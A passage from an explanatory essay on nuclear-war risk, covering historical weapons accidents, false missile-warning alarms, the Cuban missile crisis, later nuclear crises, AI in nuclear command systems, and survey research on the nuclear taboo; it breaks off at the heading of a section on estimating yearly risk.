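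Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and its four bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris. The Air Force kept a bomber above Thule at all hours to watch the early-warning radar there, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack was the reason. The bomber was meant to prevent misunderstanding, but it carried hydrogen bombs, and an accident near the radar could easily have been mistaken for an attack. The United States ended its airborne alert flights soon after the crash.

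In September 1980, an airman doing routine maintenance on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded in its silo. According to NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the blast threw the nine-megaton warhead into a ditch 200 yards away. The warhead did not explode, but it was closely related to the B53 bomb, one of the four weapons on Sandia's urgent list.

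In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that they thought carried no nuclear warheads. The pilots flew them to Louisiana without knowing what was on board, and the Air Force took about a day and a half to notice that the six weapons were missing. A warhead's design cannot prevent this kind of custody failure, although a thief would still have had to get past the warhead's locks.

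Nearly all of this detail comes from the United States, mainly because journalists and researchers there can request government records. One request by Schlosser produced a 245-page document on accidents that covered only ten years. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen cases in which a country came close to using nuclear weapons, none of them involving China or North Korea. It warns against treating the lack of known incidents as a sign of safety. The Soviet Union had accidents too. In 1986, one of its submarines sank in the Atlantic with its nuclear missiles after an explosion in a launch tube.

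### How a warning reaches a leader

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Land-based missiles are vulnerable because an enemy knows where they are. A government can avoid losing them by launching on warning, which means trusting sensors that indicate an attack and firing the missiles before any enemy warhead has landed.

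An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how much of that time each American warning system provided during the Cold War.

| Sensor | What it detects | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | The heat of a missile's engines | 25–30 minutes |
| Radars in the far north | Warheads rising above the horizon | About 15 minutes |
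| Radars watching the coasts | Missiles from nearby submarines | 3–7 minutes |

Data from warning sensors went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. Officers there checked whether different sensors agreed. If they couldn't dismiss the warning, the Pentagon's command centre held a conference call with senior commanders. A more serious kind of call could bring in the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Missile crews would then need time to receive and check the order.

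In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, objected to a new option in the American war plan for firing land-based missiles during an attack. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon had telephoned him about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon, which turned out to be a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

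### 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces all showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack. That is hard to reconcile with a document from the National Security Archive, in which NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

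NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Officials incorrectly told the press that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

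Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. In the early hours of 3 June, warning messages showed 2 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and then 200. NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages with a missile count of zero, and a faulty chip costing 46 cents had apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert. On 6 June the computers produced almost identical information. According to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers dealt with it without another conference call, though some bomber crews again started their engines.

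One famous story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates attributed the alarm to a training tape, which matches the November incident, but the time of the call matches the June one. He heard the story second-hand and may have merged the two.

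Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alarms but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. He also reported that testers had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again. When journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and responded in kind, a defence official could only express the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

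### September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites were meant to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, they signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that the alarm was probably caused by sunlight reflected off high clouds, which looked like the heat of rocket engines. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which was supposed to keep reflected sunlight out of their sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields in Montana and the satellite on duty lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. The Soviet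 Union later added a satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle and, according to Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

Petrov doubted the warning because no radar had confirmed it, he knew the satellite system was new and had problems, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that he was covering for a sick colleague and later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

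Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no power to launch anything. Pavel Podvig, one of the three scientists who explained the alarm, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button". In his view, the alert probably went automatically to higher commands, and Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. The 2000 article called the incident "all but disastrous", so Podvig seems to have become less worried. His account of Soviet procedure is a good reason to think Petrov's decision was not the last barrier to a Soviet launch, but it is less certain how leaders who feared an American first strike would have followed that procedure.

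### January 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was about the size of an American Trident missile and much bigger than earlier Norwegian rockets, according to the Nuclear Museum. Russian officers considered whether it might be a single warhead meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified neighbouring governments in December, but the message never reached the radar crews.

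The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to follow the rocket with his generals. Wright (2015) writes in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the launch led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

Russia Matters' collection of accounts, *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), gives good reasons for doubt. In it, Podvig rated the danger at "3 out of 10" and thought it very unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Yeltsin had a motive, because the war in Chechnya had made his army look weak. The branch that ran the warning system was also fighting a takeover and wanted to look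 useful. But Podvig had earlier written, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. Russia has never released records that would settle this. Even the more alarming accounts mostly agree that officers recognised within minutes that the rocket was harmless.

### How much to believe an alarm

How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let p be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour and f the chance of a false alarm in that hour. If the system never misses a real attack, then

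P(attack, given an alarm) = p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose the system gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months, and the chance of an attack in calm times is one in a million per hour. The probability that an alarm means a real attack is then 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 percent. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per hour, that probability rises to about 91 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a warning officers would rightly dismiss in a quiet week could look convincing in a crisis, even if the equipment is no more reliable.

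A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose a radar would miss a real attack one time in a hundred.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, calm | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, but the radar sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, with independent errors | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Waiting for the radar takes about half of the warning time for an intercontinental missile, and a missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time to wait. The last row also depends on the two systems failing for unrelated reasons. In November 1979 three command centres saw the same apparent attack, but all three got it from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

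False alarms can also come in clusters. From October 1979 to June 1980, the United States had at least five in under 6,000 hours. At that rate, an alarm during the crisis described above would be only slightly more likely than not to mean a real attack.

### Normal accidents or working safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways designers can't foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards can make this worse because they add complexity. Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is the bomber that watched the radar at Thule. If a bomb had exploded there, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which is what headquarters expected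 to see in a Soviet attack.

Sagan also thought the military learned too little from its false alarms. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician, when the fault lay in a design that let test data and broken parts produce believable warnings. He pointed out that the same alarms could have gone worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, worried that the option to launch during an attack had weakened the older safeguard of confirming the attack before responding.

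The opposing view is that the safeguards worked every time. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate committee's report to argue that the false warnings did not bring the United States close to war. The Russian military said much the same about the 1995 alarm, which its officers stopped at the right point.

The evidence supports this view for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when computers produced false data but independent satellites and radars showed no attack. The evidence is weaker for Goldsboro, where a single event defeated most of the safeguards at once. It is also of little use for judging the risk in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and each side can see the other preparing its forces. Most of these alarms came at quieter times, although there were also false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. We therefore can't simply calculate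 a yearly risk from a record without a disaster.

### AI in warning and command

Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile silos.

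Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems. Every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret, so Kristensen and Korda can only assume that AI mainly does support work, such as predicting equipment maintenance needs, running training simulators and handling routine monitoring, and that it has little role in targeting or launch decisions.

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official documents along with technical, industry and press reports. The United States has published the most. American uses include diagnostics for command systems and OpenAI models at the laboratories that look after the warheads. She lists Chinese uses of AI in radars and early-warning platforms, but China's government says little about its command structure. Indian officials mostly avoid the subject.

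Public commitments to human control are also uneven. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a Chinese white paper in November 2025 mentioned human control only over "relevant weapon systems", and the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 to confirm or change the American promise. In 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urged Trump and Xi to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

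The word "informing" matters because the errors behind the false alarms were in the information officers received, well before any decision to launch. Some Chinese experts argue that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. With examples, it could probably learn to filter out sunlight on clouds. But in 1983 the satellites were new and Soviet engineers had not foreseen that reflection, and no country has data from a real nuclear attack. Chatham House warns that programmers can't anticipate every situation, and that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. Petrov could question the computer partly because he was an engineer who knew its faults. An officer with a few minutes to judge an AI system's assessment would need similar knowledge of that system, as well as sensor data it had not processed.

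## The Cuban missile crisis and later crises between nuclear powers

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most historians regard the crisis that followed as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to fight. But on one Saturday their pilots, air-defence officers and sailors did several things that neither leader had ordered and that either side could have mistaken for the start of a war.

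### Why the missiles were in Cuba

Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which Cuban exiles had tried to overthrow with American help in 1961. He also wanted to make up quickly for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities. At the peak of the crisis, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Khrushchev could also point to an American precedent, since the United States had put 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

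On 16 October Kennedy saw U-2 spy plane photographs of the launch sites. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back, but the crews already in Cuba kept working. By 27 October they could fire from all 24 of their medium-range launchers, according to their commander's report (National Security Archive, 2013).

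### Saturday, 27 October

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Captain Charles Maultsby takes off from Alaska in a U-2, bound for the North Pole |
| 9:30 a.m. | Moscow forbids its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without orders |
| 10:00 a.m. | Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 enters Cuban airspace |
| 11:20 a.m. | Soviet missiles shoot Anderson down |
| About noon | Maultsby strays into Soviet airspace |
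| 1:45 p.m. | Kennedy hears about Maultsby |
| 2:03 p.m. | Kennedy hears that Anderson is missing |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands in Alaska |
| About 5:00 p.m. | The captain of the submarine B-59 reportedly orders his nuclear torpedo made ready |
| 7:45 p.m. | Robert Kennedy meets the Soviet ambassador |
| Late evening | B-59 surfaces among American warships |

Anderson photographed Soviet positions for 81 minutes. He flew over a battery of Soviet cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo, according to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that Soviet regimental commanders were pressing for permission to fire. Stepan Grechko, the general in charge of air defence, tried to telephone General Issa Pliyev, who commanded all Soviet forces on the island. HistoryNet reports that an aide said Pliyev was unavailable, possibly because of his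 kidney disease. Grechko himself gave the order to fire, and Anderson was killed.

When a U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba, the danger lay in how Kennedy would respond. His advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a U-2. "They've fired the first shot," said Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, according to Space Daily. Kennedy believed Moscow had escalated deliberately, but he did not order the reprisal.

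The Soviet side of this incident is well documented, although the details of the telephone call come from much later recollections. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) gave the time of the attack and explained that the aim was to keep Anderson's photographs out of American hands. In a telegram the same day, Malinovsky, the defence minister, told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging.

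Maultsby was collecting air samples to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights dazzled him, so he could not navigate by the stars, and he flew into the Soviet Far East. Fighters from two bases tried to intercept him. The US Air Force could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air-defence radio, but it did not dare tell him where he was, because that would have revealed the eavesdropping. Navigators told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel while leaving Soviet airspace and glided for much of the way home.

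Two American F-102 fighters took off to escort Maultsby and intercept the Soviet aircraft. When the alert level rose earlier that week, ground crews had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Their pilots were therefore carrying nuclear weapons into a possible dogfight, with no time to consult Washington. There was no fight, because Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the Soviet fighters could shoot him down.

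The National Security Archive (2008) based this account on flight maps and timed Pentagon notes that the journalist Michael Dobbs had found. The Air Force told McNamara about the missing plane more than an hour and a half after it had crossed the border. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. One American general later remembered McNamara shouting that the president must call Moscow on the hotline, but there was no hotline in 1962. Even a senior witness can misremember such a day, and most of the evidence about the submarine B-59 also comes from memory, so it calls for the same caution.

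### What happened aboard B-59

B-59 was one of four Soviet diesel submarines sent to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its 22. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes. It signaled submarines to surface by dropping small practice depth charges. The State Department had informed the Soviet Foreign Ministry of this procedure, but the Soviet captains said they never received the message.

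The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the radio-interception team aboard. Orlov recalled that the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The charges sounded to him like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. By his account, after about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not contact Moscow, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface. George Mason University dates the torpedo order to about 5 p.m.

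In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers to fire the torpedo, and Maslennikov agreed but Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this account but warns that the details are controversial. Orlov described no vote or veto. Serhii Plokhy, a Harvard historian, writes in *Nuclear Folly* (2021) that the three officers had agreed to vote on firing the torpedo, but Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that he does not confirm that they voted.

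According to recent research, the danger was greatest later, after the submarine had surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over it, firing its guns and dropping flares. Plokhy writes that Savitsky thought he was under attack and rushed below, calling for the torpedo. The signals officer behind him got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling an apology and called the captain back. Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the destroyer *Cony*, had sent it by searchlight.

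Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, confirmed much of the setting but did not mention his own role. He described twelve overflights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. He said that a captain could have dived by instinct after the first burst, and that once he was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline he resented.

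American ships' logs record that the navy dropped practice charges and that B-59 surfaced that evening. The evidence for the torpedo order is testimony that veterans gave decades later. Savitsky died without giving a public account, and the officers' draft report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. Captain Ryurik Ketov, who supplied the story of the blocked hatch, commanded a different submarine. The witnesses also disagree about how far the order got. The National Security Archive says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, while in Plokhy's account the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, passed it on and Savitsky later had the torpedo doors closed. Russia has not opened its files on the operation.

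Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since several men aboard said so and Arkhipov, who had every reason to deny it, never did. Arkhipov probably helped calm him. But Savitsky reportedly ordered only that the torpedo be prepared, and no one can show that Arkhipov was "the man who saved the world". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded more broadly that broken equipment and bad communications might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once.

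### What Washington did not know

Kennedy's advisers correctly assumed that warheads for the medium-range missiles had reached Cuba. They did not know that the Soviet forces also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve were for short-range Luna rockets and six were bombs for aircraft. American intelligence never found any of them. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon, although Soviet plans included a nuclear attack on Guantánamo. They also thought the island held about 10,000 Soviet troops, when there were about 43,000.

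An American invasion would therefore have faced nuclear weapons that its planners had discounted. The medium-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but officers in Cuba could physically fire the tactical weapons without codes. Whether they had permission is disputed. In September the defence ministry drafted an order letting Pliyev use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that commanders had received the same permission orally.

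On the morning of 27 October, Washington time, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "categorically" prohibited Pliyev (code-named PAVLOV) from using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive still thinks Soviet troops would almost certainly have used them against a landing, which is a reasonable guess about men under bombardment. Less than two hours after the telegram, Grechko showed that a general who couldn't reach his superior might act alone, though he used a conventional missile.

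McNamara learned about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992. Ignorance of them may have made the Americans bolder, since Kennedy came close to ordering air strikes and an invasion without knowing what an invasion might provoke.

The tactical warheads also nearly made Cuba a nuclear power. The deal that ended the crisis didn't mention them, and in early November the Soviet government approved a plan to train Cubans and gradually hand over all the weapons still on the island. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy, turned against the idea as he realised how little control Moscow had over Castro, who was ordering his gunners to fire at American aircraft. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro, falsely, that an unpublished Soviet law forbade such transfers. A telegram in which Malinovsky ordered all 98 warheads home is dated 20 November, so others in Moscow had evidently reached the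 same view, although Mikoyan often gets the credit for the decision. The warheads left on 1 December without American intelligence noticing.

### A public pledge and a secret trade

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added a demand that it withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy replied formally to the first offer and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to deal with the demand about Turkey.

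Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if the Americans began to return fire over Cuba, a chain reaction would start that would be very hard to stop. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey. Removal would take four or five months, and the president could say nothing about it in public because NATO had formally approved the deployment. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer the next day but called this a request, not an ultimatum.

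Khrushchev accepted on the morning of 28 October. He had other reasons to hurry besides this message. His officers had shot down an American plane without asking him, and Castro, expecting an invasion, had sent a cable urging him to attack the United States with nuclear weapons. According to The American Scholar, Khrushchev recalled that when an aide read the cable aloud, he and his colleagues looked at one another in silence for a long time.

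The Kennedys avoided leaving any written record of the trade. When Khrushchev described it in a private letter, Robert Kennedy objected that the letter misrepresented their conversation (*Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General*, National Security Archive, 1962). But Dobrynin reported that Kennedy had confirmed the understanding the same day, provided that nobody linked it to Cuba (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962). The Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963 without knowing why.

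Keeping the trade secret protected the alliance but misled people who wanted to learn from the crisis. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022), a Pentagon study drew the wrong conclusions because its writers didn't know about the trade. Both leaders made concessions, but Kennedy made his bigger one in private, so anyone who knew only the public terms could easily conclude that Khrushchev had given way to threats alone.

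Within a year the two governments had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The hotline addressed the slow communication that had led Khrushchev to broadcast a message over the radio during the crisis. Lewis and colleagues warn that a hotline can give a false sense of security, because the people at either end may still distrust each other or have bad information. It also wouldn't have helped Savitsky, who couldn't reach his own headquarters.

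### Was there a war scare in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations with the Soviet Union were at their worst in years. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) treats the episode as a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation.

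Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, disputes this. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) used Soviet-bloc sources to argue that the bloc's observers watched the exercise calmly. He also found that Project RYaN, usually described as the source of Soviet fears, was nowhere near operational at the time. RYaN was an intelligence programme to look for signs of a Western first strike.

The opposing evidence comes mainly from American intelligence. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, had received reports of unusual Soviet activity during the exercise and recommended against raising the American alert level in response. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that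 his restraint may have prevented an accidental war. In 2021, after Miles's article, the State Department published a memorandum in which Perroots described Soviet air units in Eastern Europe going on alert and preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

That memorandum poses a problem for Miles's argument, but it doesn't show that anyone in the Kremlin was planning to attack. Armed forces often raise their readiness when an enemy holds a large exercise. The record is better evidence of a local alert than of a frightened leadership. Writers have also made basic factual errors. A letter in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrected a scholarly article that dated the exercise to 2–11 November, although it began on the 7th.

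### Ukraine in 2022

In the autumn of 2022 the American government thought Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Russian troops had fled the area around Kharkiv, and Ukrainian forces were closing in on the city of Kherson. President Vladimir Putin had said in September that the United States had "created a precedent" at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Stallard (2026), in *The new nuclear terror*, writes that the CIA reportedly put the chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Russia's rout in Ukraine continued. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, gives the same figure, but only if Ukraine's advance threatened Crimea. Russia did lose Kherson that November, but Ukrainian troops never came close to retaking Crimea. If the estimate was about Crimea, its condition was never met, so we can't judge from the outcome whether it was too high.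 If it was about any further collapse, the analysts may have been too pessimistic, or American warnings may have deterred Putin.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly warned of "catastrophic consequences". William Burns, the head of the CIA, repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart in Ankara. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, told the Russian defence minister that a nuclear attack would make the United States reconsider every limit on its role in the war.

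Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much this mattered. The intelligence remains secret, and Stallard points out that a nuclear strike was always of dubious use on the battlefield, since dispersed troops make a poor target. Putin could also benefit from the fear of a nuclear strike without launching one, because it made Western governments slower to send Ukraine advanced weapons.

### India and Pakistan in 2025

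In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and bombed sites there on 7 May. Over the next four days the two countries fought what Bunn calls the first large-scale air combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The strikes went deeper than any between them in fifty years. India targeted an air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

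On 10 May Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister soon denied that any meeting was scheduled. There is no public evidence that either country prepared a warhead, so the announcement looks more like a signal, aimed at Washington as much as at Delhi, than a step towards nuclear use. A ceasefire took effect the same day. Pakistan thanked President Trump for arranging it, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed it directly.

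Nuclear weapons didn't prevent the fighting, though its quick ending may suggest that they make governments careful. Each recent clash has also gone further than the one before. India raided across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019, and hit air bases across the country in 2025. If each government concludes that it can safely go a little further each time, one of them may eventually cross the other's limit without knowing where it is.

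### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Deterrence is the most common explanation for why these crises didn't end in nuclear war. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has little to gain from attacking first, which fits how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved, since both gave up things they wanted once war seemed close. It fits Savitsky much less well, because the threat of retaliation can't deter a captain who thinks the war has already begun. Bunn notes that leaders could also use a nuclear weapon deliberately if they believed a limited strike would save them from a devastating defeat and the enemy wouldn't dare respond in kind.

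Deterrence also can't easily explain why nuclear powers have not used the bomb against enemies that had none to retaliate with. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them. Both had to consider how the other superpower would react, but in the early 1950s the United States had an enormous nuclear advantage.

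Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after 1945. She considers this taboo stronger than a habit of restraint because leaders come to see the weapons as unacceptable in themselves and largely stop considering whether they would be useful. She traces it through American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo, such as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who complained about it in 1953 and wanted to destroy it.

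American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Korea offered few good targets, allies were strongly opposed, and commanders wanted to save the weapons for a war in Europe. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, prefers the term "tradition of non-use" to "taboo". He argues that governments keep up the tradition partly because breaking it would damage their reputation and encourage others to do the same. Governments could break such a tradition if the military advantage were large enough, whereas a true taboo should hold even then.

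Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this difference on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The government could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied randomly between respondents. The researchers asked which strike they preferred.

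When the nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90 percent chance of success, only about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 percent, nearly 40 percent did, and when it fell to 45 percent, about half did. Most people therefore avoided nuclear weapons when a conventional strike was just as likely to succeed, but many dropped their objection when it was less likely to, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo.

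Polls suggest that American support for the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen. Gallup found 85 percent approval in August 1945, while Pew found in 2015 that 56 percent thought the bombings justified. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino suspected that the change was partly an illusion, because Americans no longer face a choice between killing enemy civilians and losing their own soldiers.

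They invented a war that recreated it. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can fight on to Tehran, losing another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
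| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

The two attacks that kill 100,000 people differ only in the weapon used. Support was about 11 percentage points lower when the weapon was nuclear, so people have some aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support by only about another 8 points.

These experiments measure the opinions of people who bear no responsibility for the result. They also offer only two options, whereas a real president could also negotiate or accept less than total victory. Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders, who have to answer to allies and live with the consequences, so a survey of the public can't refute it. But in a democracy the taboo is supposed to work partly through public opinion, by making nuclear use politically ruinous. These results suggest that about half the country would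 approve if an American president used a nuclear weapon in a war with heavy losses.

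## Estimating the yearly chance of nuclear war

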